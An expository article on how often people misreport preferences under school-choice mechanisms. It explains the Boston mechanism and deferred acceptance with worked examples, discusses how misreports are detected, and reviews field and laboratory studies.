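# How often people misreport their preferences in real mechanisms

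## Mechanisms, truthful reports and how a misreport is detected

In economics, a mechanism is a fixed rule that turns people's reported preferences into an outcome, such as school places or an election winner. School districts, universities, hospitals and electoral authorities all run mechanisms. By 2008, New York City was using one to place more than 90,000 students a year in about 500 school programmes (Haeringer and Klijn, *Constrained School Choice*, 2008). A misreport is a report that differs from the person's true preferences, whether because they acted strategically, misunderstood the mechanism or made a slip, such as entering two schools in the wrong order.

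Misreports can harm people other than those who make them. An assignment that looks fair given the submitted lists may be unfair given what families wanted, and a district that treats the lists as a record of demand may expand the wrong schools. Economists therefore looked for rules under which nobody gains by lying. In *School Choice* (2003), Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proposed two such rules to school districts, and many districts have since adopted one of them, deferred acceptance. Researchers then checked whether applicants under that rule tell the truth. Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues reviewed evidence from several countries in *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) and concluded that a substantial percentage do not. Estimating that percentage is difficult, in large part because misreports are hard to define and detect.

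### How the main mechanisms work

In a school match, each applicant submits a rank-order list of the schools she would like. Each school has a fixed number of seats and a priority order for admitting applicants, set by rules, scores or lottery. Around 2000, Boston gave highest priority to children who had a sibling at the school and lived within walking distance, followed by other siblings, other children within walking distance, and then everyone else. A lottery broke ties. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez stress that state and local laws impose these priorities, so they don't reflect a school's own judgement of a child.

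The Boston mechanism, also called immediate acceptance, is named after the city whose public schools used it before switching to deferred acceptance.

1. Every applicant applies to the first school on her list. Each school admits applicants in priority order until its seats run out, and these admissions are final.
2. Everyone who met a rejection applies to the second school on her list. A school with seats left fills them in priority order, again for good. A full school turns everyone away, whatever their priority.
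3. The rounds continue down the lists until every applicant has a place or has run out of schools.

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, makes the admissions provisional.

1. Every applicant applies to the first school on her list. Each school holds its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected applicant applies to the next school on her list. That school compares the newcomers with the applicants it already holds, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the others, including people it held a round earlier.
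3. When a round produces no rejections, the provisional places become final.

Two other procedures come up often. In a serial dictatorship, applicants take turns in a fixed order, and each receives the remaining option she ranks highest on her list. Under top trading cycles, applicants trade their priorities. Each applicant points to her highest-ranked remaining school, and each school points to its highest-priority remaining applicant. When these choices form a loop, the applicants in it get the schools they point to and leave.

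### Ann, Ben and Cam

A market with three applicants and one seat per school is enough to show why the timing of admissions matters.

| Applicant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | A | B | C |
| Cam | B | C | A |

School A puts Ben first. School B orders them Ann, Cam, Ben. The order at school C plays no part.

If all three are honest under the Boston mechanism, Ann and Ben apply to A in the first round and Cam applies to B. A admits Ben, B admits Cam, and Ann has no seat. In the second round Ann applies to B, where she has the highest priority, but the seat is gone, so she ends up at C, her last choice. If she had ranked B first, her priority would have won her the seat over Cam. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues note in *The Boston Public School Match* that a student who misses her first choice may find her later choices full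 of students who ranked them first.

Under deferred acceptance, the first round is the same, except that B holds Cam's place only provisionally. When Ann applies to B in the second round, B compares their priorities, keeps Ann and rejects Cam, who goes to C. Ann gets B by reporting truthfully, and no other list would get her a better school. She prefers only A to B, and Ben, who has the highest priority at A, applied there in the first round.

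The final assignment here (Ben at A, Ann at B, Cam at C) is the same one that Ann's lie produces under the Boston mechanism. But Ann has to guess correctly what Ben and Cam will do for the lie to work. If Ben had applied elsewhere, she would have lost a seat at A by putting B first. Under deferred acceptance she doesn't need to know anything about either of them.

### Strategyproofness

A mechanism is strategyproof if no one can ever get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever others report. To write this as an inequality, let t be a person's true list, m any other list she could submit, and r the lists of everybody else. Let f(t, r) be the place she receives when she submits t, and let u give the value she puts on a place. Strategyproofness requires

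u(f(t, r)) ≥ u(f(m, r)) for every t, every m and every r.

A mechanism is manipulable if the inequality fails in at least one case, meaning that some person, given some set of other people's lists, would gain from a misreport. Ann's case shows that the Boston mechanism is manipulable. Deferred acceptance (for the side that proposes), serial dictatorship and top trading cycles all satisfy the inequality as long as lists can be of any length. For elections with three or more candidates, an impossibility theorem shows that no voting rule except dictatorship is strategyproof.

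The intuition for deferred acceptance is that a rejection doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at the next school. B will compare Ann with its other applicants on priority alone, whether she applies in round one or round nine. Under the Boston mechanism, ranking a school higher works like extra priority there, so wasting a first choice hurts an applicant's chances at other schools. This intuition falls short of a proof. Rees-Jones and Shorrer (2023), in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*, note that the proofs merited publication in mathematics and operations research journals in the early 1980s, and that lecturers still set them as non-trivial exercises for doctoral students. Some seventeen-year-old applicants therefore probably don't work the result out alone.

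The inequality does not describe what people do. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that truth-telling can be a weakly dominant strategy without participants recognising, trusting or following it. Obvious strategyproofness is a stricter property meant to capture when they will recognise it. "Weakly" refers to the ≥ sign, which means that honesty is never worse than another list, but other lists may do just as well. For example, if Ann submits B, A, C under deferred acceptance, she still gets B.

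### What a limit on list length does

Many real forms limit how many options applicants can rank. New York allowed up to 12 programmes in the system that Haeringer and Klijn described. Paris allows up to 8 high schools in districts that offer between 10 and 17 (Che, Grenet and He, *Allocating Students to Schools*, 2025). Some serial dictatorships also limit list length, including those for selective high schools in Chicago and daycare places in Japan (*The Walras-Bowley Lecture*, 2025).

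Suppose Ann can list only one school. If she lists A, Ben takes the seat and she has no school. If she lists B, she gets B. But if Ben had listed a different school, listing A would have been best for her. Her best choice depends on what Ben submits, so the mechanism is no longer fully strategyproof. When students can list only one school, deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism are the same procedure, because both end after the first round.

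Haeringer and Klijn prove that part of the guarantee survives. Under deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, listing a given set of schools in their true order is never worse than listing the same schools in any other order. If the schools Ann has decided to list were the only ones she wanted, she would do best to rank them in her true order, since the unrestricted mechanism is strategyproof. Reordering them therefore can't get her a school she prefers, because her real preferences rank these schools in the same order.

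Leaving a school off a tightly limited list may be good strategy, but putting two listed schools in the wrong order never is, even though it may do no harm. It therefore helps to separate the two behaviours when looking for misreports.

### Detecting a misreport

A submitted list shows that an applicant ranked school A above school B. To call that a misreport, a researcher must also know that she preferred B, but admissions offices don't record applicants' true preferences. Researchers have several ways to detect misreports without such a record, and each produces errors.

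Laboratory experiments pay subjects more for some outcomes than for others, so the experimenter knows which report is truthful. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), a parent earned £55 for a place at her top school and £2 for a place at her bottom one, and any list out of payment order counted as untruthful. This method probably overstates how often people misreport in real mechanisms. Subjects learn an unfamiliar procedure in a few minutes, for stakes far lower than a child's schooling, and a careless swap of sixth and seventh choice counts as much as a deliberate strategy. Some may also care about things other than money, such as avoiding the disappointment of a rejection, in which case the "misreport" may be what they want. A smaller error runs in the other direction, because the information table in this experiment showed the schools from best-paying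 to worst-paying, and a subject who copied it from left to right scored as truthful even if she had understood nothing.

In the field, researchers can look for dominated choices, which are reports that can never do better than some other available report and can do worse. The clearest cases come from matches that let applicants rank the same university programme with and without a scholarship. A list that places the unfunded place above the funded one, or includes only the unfunded one, contains an obvious misrepresentation. Hardly any preference could explain such a list, although Rees-Jones and Shorrer caution that a scholarship may carry a stigma in some places. The method undercounts misreports, perhaps by a lot, because it misses applicants who swap two different programmes and those who never list a programme offered in both versions.

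Asking people whether they were truthful is cheap, and it can reach applicants whose lists look normal. Surveys probably undercount misreports too, because people who misreported out of confusion don't know they did, and people who know the official advice was to be honest may not want to admit they ignored it. Some respondents will instead report a misreport that didn't happen, because they count any thought about their chances as a departure from their "true" preferences. Rees-Jones and Shorrer consider surveys rarely ideal for measuring how often people misreport but very good for learning why. They quote interviews from Denver and New Orleans that revealed a motive no administrative record would have shown. Parents explained that they listed only one or two schools because a longer list might tell "the system" that they would be happy with a low-demand school.

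Researchers can also detect misreports without asking applicants to admit to them. They ask applicants which programme they would choose if they could get in anywhere, then compare the answer with the submitted list. In a Danish study that Che and colleagues summarise, 20% of surveyed college applicants said they would change their list if any programme would admit them. Of those, 60% had left out their favourite programme, although only 2% of applicants used all eight slots. This method tends to overstate misreporting, because a survey answer has no consequences and may express a daydream, and because an applicant loses nothing by omitting a programme she has no chance of entering. It also misses changes to the order of third and fourth choices, since it asks only about the favourite.

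When researchers have only administrative records, they estimate preferences statistically. One method uses the students' assignments and ignores the lists they submitted. Suppose four schools admit by exam score, with cutoffs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a student who scored 0.7 attends the second. She qualified for the first three schools, so if she got her favorite of these, she prefers the second to the first and the third. Researchers combine such comparisons across many students to estimate what families want, then use the estimate to test whether the submitted lists look truthful.

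Estimates of misreporting can be too low or too high, depending on the model's assumptions. If the analyst assumes that lists are truthful, misreporting is zero by construction, and a student who skipped an elite school because admission seemed hopeless is treated as disliking elite schools. If the analyst assumes that every list is the best response to the applicant's beliefs, real mistakes are attributed to strange beliefs or tastes. The approach based on assignments handles harmless mistakes much better, but it discards most of the information in the lists, and a family can appear to have misreported when it has unusual tastes that the model leaves out.

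### A rate needs its denominator

Suppose 10,000 people apply to university, 1,000 of them list a programme both with and without a scholarship, and 200 of those rank the unfunded version first. The rate of obvious misrepresentation is 20% among the 1,000 applicants the method could have caught and 2% among all applicants. Neither figure is the share of applicants who misreported, which could be far higher. The rates of 17% to 35% that Rees-Jones and Shorrer give for three large matches are like the 20% figure, because they cover only people whose lists made the mistake possible.

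The standard of truthfulness matters just as much. Suppose an applicant prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, but submits the list a, c, d. She fails what Che and colleagues call strict truth-telling, which requires her to rank every school in order of preference. She also fails weak truth-telling, which requires her to like every unlisted school less than all the listed ones. But she is truthful by a looser standard that requires only the schools she lists to be in the right order.

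Two experiments can both count only exact matches as truthful and still differ greatly in how strict that test is. Under deferred acceptance, 26% of the parents in the study by Freer and colleagues submitted their exact ranking of seven schools. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, the corresponding figure was 29% for three schools. Someone who ranks schools at random has a one in six chance of matching the true ranking with three schools, and a one in 5,040 chance with seven.

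### Misreports that changed the outcome

A payoff-relevant misreport is one that changes the outcome for the person who submits it. Under deferred acceptance, Ann would get B if she reported truthfully, and she still gets B if she submits B, A, C. If she submits A, C, B instead, she loses A to Ben and is placed at C, while Cam keeps the seat at B that Ann could have had. Both lists are misreports and dominated choices, but only the second leaves her worse off.

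When researchers know subjects' true preferences, they can test directly whether a misreport changed the outcome. Cerrone and colleagues replaced each untruthful list with the subject's true ranking, held everyone else's list fixed and ran the mechanism again. In the treatments that resemble an ordinary school match, subjects were truthful about equally often under deferred acceptance (29%) and the Boston mechanism (28%). Under deferred acceptance, only about 9% of the untruthful lists, or roughly 6% of all lists, changed the subject's assignment, always for the worse. Under the Boston mechanism, almost two thirds of the untruthful lists did, or nearly half of all lists. The truth-telling rates alone would not have shown this difference. Of the misreports that changed an assignment under the Boston mechanism, about 40% earned the subject more and 60% earned less.

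The other 91% may still have been risky, because the test relies on hindsight. Ann's list B, A, C did no harm because Ben happened to want A. If there had been a one-in-ten chance that he would go elsewhere, she would have given up a one-in-ten chance of her favourite school, and the final assignment would not show it. Misplacing a school is free of risk only if it could not change the applicant's assignment, however the other lists and any lottery turned out. This is true, for example, when the school would never admit her, or when a school she prefers and has put first would admit her whenever this one did, but applicants sometimes misjudge their chances of admission.

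Misreports that don't hurt the applicants who make them can still mislead anyone who uses the lists later. If a reform opens up schools that used to be out of reach, applicants who had left them off will start to list them, so the old lists will predict new assignments poorly. In simulations by Che and colleagues, predictions that kept the old lists fixed got 40% of assignments wrong after such a change, while predictions based on preferences estimated from the assignments got fewer than 5% wrong.

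## Boston and New Haven: school choice under rules that reward strategy

Under the Boston mechanism, a family can get its child into a better school by misreporting its preferences. Families can therefore lose by being honest, and they can also lose by misreporting based on bad information. Economists have found both kinds of loss in the cities that used the mechanism, but they disagree about how common each is and whether a strategyproof rule would leave families better off.

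### What Boston told its parents

Boston's school district suggested that families rank schools strategically. Its 2004 guide for parents said that for a better chance at their "first choice" (the quotation marks are the district's), they should "consider choosing less popular schools". The West Zone Parents Group, a volunteer organisation, gave more specific advice at a meeting in October 2003. A family could rank an undersubscribed school it liked first, or it could take a chance on a popular school and put a less popular, "safe" one second. On the group's email list, parents shared information about how many siblings would enter a school that year and who else was ranking it first.

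Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, collected this advice while working with the district. After a 2003 *Boston Globe* story described the system's weaknesses, the district gave the economists its records and asked them to show that families were gaming it. Some officials were sceptical at first. The economists asked them to name the city's most popular elementary school, and they named the Lyndon. When asked whether every family nearby ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because you couldn't get in without priority.

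### A mistake whatever the family wants

The economists looked for an error they could recognise from a student's list alone. They call a school overdemanded if more students rank it first than it has seats. Such a school fills up in the first round, so a student who lists it second has no chance of getting in, and while she applies there, other students take second-round seats at her third choice. If she deleted the overdemanded school, each of her later choices would move up a round and she would lose nothing, however much she likes the school. Listing it first may be worth the gamble, because she then has a chance of a seat.

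Listing a school second when it will have no seats left over isn't strictly a dominated choice, because it is a mistake only given what other families do. A parent who wrongly expected leftover seats had a reason to list the school second. Families could look up demand from earlier years, but the lists don't show which parents misunderstood the rules and which hadn't checked the numbers.

The lists for 2001–02 suggest that some parents knew about the trap and many did not.

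| School | Who could apply | Seats | Ranked it first | Ranked it second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyndon | West Zone | 50 | 151 | 45 |
| Quincy | North Zone | 112 | 187 | 35 |
| Hernandez | Whole city | 42 | 115 | 84 |
| Timilty (middle school) | Whole city | 263 | 618 | 536 |

Nobody in the last column had any chance of a seat at that school. Few families made this mistake with the two zone schools, but hundreds made it with the Timilty. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues think applicants to citywide schools lacked a neighbourhood parents' group to warn them. At any one school, a steep drop from first to second choices could reflect taste, if people either love the school or don't care for it. But across four years of elementary school data, the drop was larger at schools that had been more oversubscribed the year before, as one would expect if parents watch demand.

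Of the 15,135 students in the main analysis, 2,910 (19%) listed two overdemanded schools as their top two choices. Of these, 782 (27%) went unassigned, meaning that they got no school on their list, compared with less than 2% of everyone else. The mistake of listing an overdemanded school second doesn't explain most of that gap, since students who want popular schools are more likely to go unassigned anyway. To measure the mistake's effect, the economists deleted the second school from each list and ran the mechanism again. With that change, 63 of the 782 unassigned students would have got a school they had listed.

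The 63 cases are 0.4% of all applicants. This is a lower bound because it covers only one error and one way of repairing it, and leaves out students who got a worse school than they could have had. Another repair, dropping the first choice, would have given a listed school to 308 of the 782, but some of those families may have preferred to take the gamble. The economists' reconstruction of the mechanism also failed to match roughly 6% to 8% of the actual assignments. The 63 cases therefore establish that some families hurt themselves for no possible benefit, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many did.

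About 80% of applicants got the school they had ranked first, but some had ranked it first because they expected to get in, so the figure did not measure how many got the school they most wanted. At a public hearing in June 2005, one parent described taking dozens of phone calls a year from other families and having to tell them "don't make your first choice your first choice". The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that a strategyproof algorithm "levels the playing field" by protecting parents who strategize badly or not at all. A task force had preferred top trading cycles, but officials were uneasy about letting families trade a priority meant for siblings, and in July the School Committee voted for deferred acceptance.

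Switching to deferred acceptance carried little risk even if parents were slow to adapt. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues ran it on the lists parents had submitted under the Boston mechanism, 74% of elementary school applicants got their top-listed school, compared with 78% under the Boston mechanism.

### New Haven: strategy with the wrong odds

The Boston study could not determine what share of families misreported. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2018) came closer to an answer in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*. They interviewed 417 households at home in New Haven, Connecticut, whose children were about to enter ninth grade in 2015 or 2017, and matched the answers to the applications on file. The city used the Boston mechanism in 2017 and a very similar one in 2015, and families could list up to four schools.

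The interviewers asked parents which school they would pick if they could have any school for certain. Among those who had applied, 32% had put a different school first. About half of these had put their second favourite first, which is a natural way to play safe. Applications therefore gave a distorted picture of demand. Co-op Arts, an arts school, was the favourite of 19% of the families but came first on 11% of applications, while a science and engineering school was the favourite of 11% and came first on 22%.

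Of the families that did not put their favourite school first, 48% put first a school that was harder to get into than their favourite would have been. These families, 16% of all applicants in the sample, gave up a better chance at a school they liked more.

Their beliefs about admission help to explain why. The interviewers showed parents hypothetical applications and asked them to estimate their chances of getting into the schools listed first and second. Kapor and colleagues then calculated the true chances by drawing 200 artificial applicant pools from the real one and running the mechanism on each. Parents' estimates were off by 37 percentage points on average. They underestimated their chances at a school listed first by an average of 12 points and overestimated them at a school listed second by an average of 30. The true chance of getting into a school falls sharply when it moves from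 first to second on the list, and parents hardly adjusted for this. Only 21% correctly answered a question about this penalty with three possible answers, fewer than the third expected from random guessing, though just 5% described the process as difficult.

Parents acted on these beliefs. Among families with the same true chances of admission, those in the most optimistic quarter were 17 percentage points more likely to list their favourite first than those in the most pessimistic quarter. Once beliefs were held fixed, the true chances did not predict the choice.

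The interviews took place after families knew their placements, so some parents may have changed their stated favourite to match. Kapor and colleagues tested for this and found little sign of it. Faulty memory is a bigger concern, because 28% of the applicants misremembered which school they had listed first. Excluding those applicants barely changed the results on beliefs and welfare. Still, some of the 32% probably named a favourite carelessly in the interview and had never misreported to the district.

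### The argument from intensity of preference

A serious argument for keeping a manipulable rule is that it can favor the students who want a school most. A rank-order list records which school a student prefers, but not by how much. Under deferred acceptance, a student who desperately wants a school and one who mildly prefers it submit the same list and enter the same lottery. Under the Boston mechanism, putting a popular school first is risky, so students who care less about it may rank another school first. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda showed in 2011 that this can make every student better off on average when students agree on the order of the schools and lotteries decide priority.

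Suppose Dee, Eli and Fay all prefer school A to B and B to C. Each school has one seat, and a lottery breaks ties. The numbers show how much each student values each school.

| Student | A | B | C | Average result under deferred acceptance | Average result under the Boston mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Eli | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Fay | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

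Under deferred acceptance, all three submit A, B, C, and each has a one in three chance of each school. Under the Boston mechanism, Eli does best by misreporting his preferences and putting B first. This helps all three, because he is certain of a seat he values almost as much as A, and Dee and Fay each have an even chance at A.

The benefit depends on people judging their odds correctly. If Dee wrongly decides she can't get into A and puts B first, she competes with Eli for a seat she hardly wants. Her average result falls to 0.5 and Eli's to 2.5, both worse than under deferred acceptance, while Fay gets into A without competition.

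Families' rankings in New Haven partly reflected how strongly they preferred their favourite school. In the 2017 interviews, parents said whether they would prefer a gamble between their favourite and a neighbourhood school to a guaranteed place at their second choice. Among those willing to gamble, 24% had ranked another school ahead of their favourite, compared with 39% of the rest. Whether the benefit of capturing this information outweighed the harm from families' errors depends on the size of each.

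### Why the welfare result depends on beliefs

Kapor and colleagues answered it with a statistical model that measures welfare in miles of travel.

1. They estimated how much each family valued each school, using the submitted applications, the decisions to accept or decline a place, and the favourites named in the interviews. If a school is worth five miles to a family, the family would travel five miles farther to attend it.
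2. They estimated what families believed about their chances, and assumed that each family had submitted the application that looked best given those beliefs.
3. They calculated what each family could really expect from that application, using the true chances. Compared with a neighbourhood school or leaving the district, the average family gained the equivalent of 14.4 miles per trip.
4. They replaced the mechanism with deferred acceptance, assumed truthful lists, and calculated again. The average gain rose to 18.3 miles, so deferred acceptance won by 3.9.
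5. They repeated the estimation without the interviews, assuming that every family knew its true chances. Deferred acceptance now lost by 1.8 miles.

The comparison between the Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance reverses because the last step assumes that families make no mistakes. If families know the odds, one that applies to a long shot must want that school very badly, and one that avoids a popular school can't care much about it. The Boston mechanism then appears to reward families for the strength of their preferences, while deferred acceptance has no errors to prevent under this assumption. When the interviews are taken into account, many of the same lists turn out to be based on wrong odds, and those families end up with worse placements than they could have had.

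The model also gives a rough estimate of the benefit that theorists describe in the intensity argument. If every family in New Haven had known its true chances, the old mechanism would have been worth 18.9 miles, about half a mile more than deferred acceptance. Wrong beliefs reduced its value by 4.5 miles, about eight times that benefit. In the simulations, the old mechanism caught up with deferred acceptance only when belief errors had almost entirely disappeared, so better information would not easily have made it as good.

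The direction of this result is more reliable than its size in miles. In a simpler version of the model, which leaves out the decision to accept or decline a place, deferred acceptance is better by 0.9 miles with the interview data and worse by 0.2 miles without it. About 40% of households do better under deferred acceptance, 30% see no change, and the remaining 30% or so do worse, including some who had judged the odds well while others misjudged them.

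Step 4 assumes that families tell the truth under deferred acceptance, but many applicants don't. Kapor and colleagues therefore let some families keep submitting their old strategic lists under the new rule, which still limited lists to four schools. The advantage of deferred acceptance was 3.5 miles when everyone was truthful, 1.2 miles when three quarters of families kept their old lists, and close to zero only when all of them did.

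### Cambridge, Barcelona, Amsterdam and Wake County

In *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, Agarwal and Somaini (2018) found strategic behaviour in Cambridge, Massachusetts, without surveying families. The city gave children priority at the two schools closest to home. A family's taste for a school should fade gradually with distance, but the share of families ranking a school first dropped suddenly, by almost 6 percentage points, at the distance where priority ended. Children who paid for their own lunch faced stiffer competition for places, and among them the drop at popular schools was 11 points. Agarwal and Somaini found no similar drop at a boundary where priority stayed the same.

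Agarwal and Somaini estimate that 85% of Cambridge students still ranked their true favourite first. Although 83% of students got the school they ranked first, only an estimated 72% got their true favourite. About a third of students, they estimate, report truthfully even when it isn't in their interest. The share who ranked their favourite first is much higher because, for many other students, doing so was also the best strategy. If families play optimally, deferred acceptance is worse for the average student than Cambridge's mechanism by the equivalent of 0.08 miles, a far smaller loss than in the comparable New Haven calculation. If the submitted lists were truthful, deferred acceptance is better. Without data on families' beliefs, the comparison again depends on what the analyst assumes about their behaviour.

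The same caution applies to Barcelona. Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell modelled parents there as either sophisticated, with correct beliefs about admission, or naive. They classified more than 90% as sophisticated and concluded that a switch to deferred acceptance would create more losers than winners. Their model leaves out families that strategize with mistaken beliefs about their chances of admission, the most common type in New Haven.

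Amsterdam offers a better check because researchers asked students directly about their preferences. *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (de Haan, Gautier and colleagues, 2015) reports a 2013 survey in which students moving to secondary school ranked up to ten schools and gave them points, with a promise that their answers would not affect admission. About 8% had applied to a school other than their favourite, compared with 32% in New Haven and an estimated 15% in Cambridge. As in New Haven, students with only a slight preference for their favourite were more likely to apply elsewhere. A majority of students could expect more points under Amsterdam's version of the Boston mechanism, but the average was higher under deferred acceptance with a single lottery because the minority who did worse under the Boston rule lost more than the majority gained.

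In the journal version, De Haan, Gautier and colleagues (2023) attribute the advantage of deferred acceptance to strategic mistakes. Switching to deferred acceptance would give students over 90% of what they would gain if everyone played the Boston mechanism optimally, and the corresponding figure in New Haven is nearly 90%. The results are similar even though the two cities have very different rates of misreporting, which suggests that how well people strategize matters more than how many do.

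### Who loses when others strategize

Payzant's concern about a level playing field also appears in economic theory. In a 2008 model by the economists Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, which Kapor and colleagues cite, the Boston mechanism benefits sophisticated students and harms naive ones. Ann was in the naive students' position when she lost the seat at B by ranking schools honestly.

Dur, Hammond and Morrill (2018), in *Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms*, compared sophisticated and sincere students in Wake County, North Carolina. They counted students who returned to the school choice website several times as sophisticated and those who visited once as sincere. The sophisticated students were 9.6 percentage points more likely to get into a preferred school. Repeat visitors may differ from other families in ways besides strategy, so the measure is indirect.

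In Amsterdam, students from disadvantaged neighbourhoods avoided their favourite school about as often as others, but de Haan and colleagues found that these students had the most to gain from deferred acceptance. Low-income families in New Haven also appeared to gain more than others, though the estimate is too imprecise to confirm this.

However, honest students don't always lose. Agarwal and Somaini estimate that in Cambridge, the average honest student preferred the existing system to deferred acceptance. These students ranked their favourite school first and so got priority for its seats, while more strategic families avoided it. The honest students gained more from this than they lost by missing their second and third choices.

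Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in England, which Pathak and Sönmez note banned the Boston mechanism in 2007. According to a 2025 study by Terrier and others, described by Che and colleagues, better-off families in areas with selective schools had been avoiding the most competitive schools, even though some of these would have admitted their children. After the ban, these families could apply without risk, which increased competition, and poorer children ended up in worse schools than before.

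A family that can pay for a private school may also gamble on a popular public one, because it has less to lose if it is rejected. Che and colleagues summarise Calsamiglia and Güell's results from Barcelona, where only 4% of schools are private, but 14% of families who took risks with their applications enrolled in a private school when they missed their preferred public one. Akbarpour et al. (2022) prove in a model of school choice that students always prefer manipulable rules if and only if they have such an outside option. They then tested the idea in New Haven. Before the city moved to deferred acceptance, students with an outside option were more likely to rank oversubscribed, highly rated schools. The difference disappeared after the change.

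## Laboratory school choice with known preferences

The studies of Boston, New Haven and Cambridge had to infer families' preferences from surveys or from the lists they submitted. Laboratory researchers know participants' preferences because they induce them through payments. They can also run several mechanisms on the same market and compare how people behave under each.

### The Michigan experiment

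*School Choice: An Experimental Study* (Chen and Sönmez, 2006) reports the first experiment on school choice mechanisms. In the autumn of 2002, 432 University of Michigan students took part in groups of 36, each group competing for 36 seats at seven schools. A student earned $16 for a seat at her best school, $13 at the next, then $11, $9, $7, $5 and $2. She had priority at one "district" school, and she knew her own payments but nobody else's. Each student submitted a single ranking, and a volunteer drew ping-pong balls from an urn to settle the lottery.

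Most subjects in this market would earn the most from a seat at one of the same two small schools, as in a city where families agree on which schools are good. Other sessions used random payments of $1 to $16, which spread the competition more evenly. Each session used one mechanism. The table gives the share of subjects who reported truthfully.

| Market | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance | Top trading cycles |
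|---|---|---|---|
| Shared favourites | 14% | 72% | 50% |
| Random preferences | 28% | 56% | 43% |

The scoring somewhat exaggerates the gap between the mechanisms. Under deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, Chen and Sönmez ignored how a subject ordered the schools below her district school, because she could always get at least that school. Under the Boston mechanism, they generally required all seven schools to be in order. Still, in the market with shared favourites, 75% of subjects moved their district school up the list under the Boston mechanism, compared with 8% under deferred acceptance. Moving it up is a sensible precaution under the Boston mechanism, but under deferred acceptance it cannot help and may hurt.

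Under the Boston mechanism, 71% of subjects got the school they listed first, but only 28% got the school that paid them most. Boston's own figure of 80% also counted students who got the school they listed first.

Many subjects misreported even under the strategyproof mechanisms, where a misreport could only hurt them. Between 28% and 44% did so under deferred acceptance, and half or more did under top trading cycles. Chen and Sönmez also calculated that deferred acceptance produced the most efficient assignments. Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn showed in 2011 that this result depends on how many artificial markets the analyst builds by mixing lists from different sessions, so it is less reliable than the misreporting rates.

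### Information, list limits and repetition

Most later experiments have also found more honesty under deferred acceptance than under the Boston mechanism, but the level of honesty under deferred acceptance varies widely between experiments.

Experimenters vary how much subjects know about each other. Pais and Pintér (2006), in *School Choice and Information*, used a small market with three schools. In the results published in 2008, between 67% and 82% of subjects were truthful under deferred acceptance, and the rate was lowest when they had partial or full information about the others. Deferred acceptance is strategyproof, so this information should not matter, but it may prompt subjects who hear that a school is popular to look for a way around the competition. The effect isn't universal. Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School choice under complete information*, reran the Michigan market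 with shared favourites and showed subjects everyone's payments and priorities. The rate of truthfulness under deferred acceptance hardly changed, and the rate under top trading cycles rose above it.

Limits on list length have a clearer effect, and they give subjects a better reason to misreport because they break strategyproofness. In *Constrained School Choice: An Experimental Study*, Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2009) compared full and limited lists. More subjects misreported when the list was short, mostly to make room for a school where they were sure of a place.

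Practice can raise or lower the rate of truthful reporting. When Ding and Schotter had subjects play deferred acceptance 20 times, the truthful share rose from 65% to 77%. Chen and Kesten, who also ran 20 rounds, found truthful rates of 47% to 75%, according to Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2019) in *Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice*. The 47% figure comes from a six-school market, where truthful reporting fell as subjects gained experience. They knew everyone's preferences and priorities, so they could work out which schools they couldn't get into, and almost all of their lists did as well as truthful ones would have.

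How often subjects tell the truth also depends on the market. Featherstone and Niederle (2016), in *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, gave subjects time to learn and counted only the last five rounds. When subjects tended to want the same schools, 80% were truthful under deferred acceptance and 40% under the Boston mechanism. They then used a market without this overlap, where being truthful is a subject's best reply under the Boston mechanism if everyone else is truthful. In that market, 66% were truthful under deferred acceptance and 58% under the Boston mechanism, too close to tell apart. People under the Boston mechanism seem to lie less when lying no longer helps them, which suggests that they respond to incentives at least roughly.

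### Lists read from the bottom up

Some of the truthful subjects in these experiments may only have copied out the payment table. To estimate how many, Guillen and Veszteg (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, ran deferred acceptance and top trading cycles in their normal form and in a reversed form. The reversed form sends each application to the school at the bottom of the list first and then works upwards. The instructions differed by a few words, chiefly "lowest" in place of "highest". In the reversed versions, the best report is the true ranking upside down, whatever anyone else submits.

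The subjects were 209 students at Waseda University in Tokyo. Each played once against three computer players for a place at one of four schools. Each school had one seat, and the seats were worth 1,000 (about $9), 500, 200 and 50 yen. Every subject had priority at the 500-yen school, which tempted her to play safe.

| List submitted | Deferred acceptance | Reversed | Top trading cycles | Reversed |
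|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (true order) | 68% | 31% | 46% | 22% |
| B, A, C, D | 22% | 22% | 36% | 15% |
| D, C, B, A (upside down) | in "other" | 16% | in "other" | 26% |
| D, C, A, B | in "other" | 16% | in "other" | 15% |
| Other | 10% | 14% | 18% | 22% |

Under deferred acceptance, 68% of subjects submitted the best report in the normal version and 16% did in the reversed version. Under top trading cycles, the figures were 46% and 26%. In the reversed versions, 31% of subjects under deferred acceptance and 22% under top trading cycles submitted their true order, even though doing so worked against them. Guillen and Veszteg conclude that about half of the truthful reports in the normal versions come from people who submit the obvious list without thinking strategically.

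The exact share may be unreliable, because reading a list from the bottom is strange, and a person might see that an honest list is safe without being able to invent an upside-down one. But subjects could follow the reversed procedure about as well as the normal one. In a practice assignment, 71% found the solution under reversed deferred acceptance and 64% under the normal version. Only a third then submitted either of the two lists in the table that put the worst schools on top, so many subjects could apply the rules to an example without seeing what the rules meant for their own lists.

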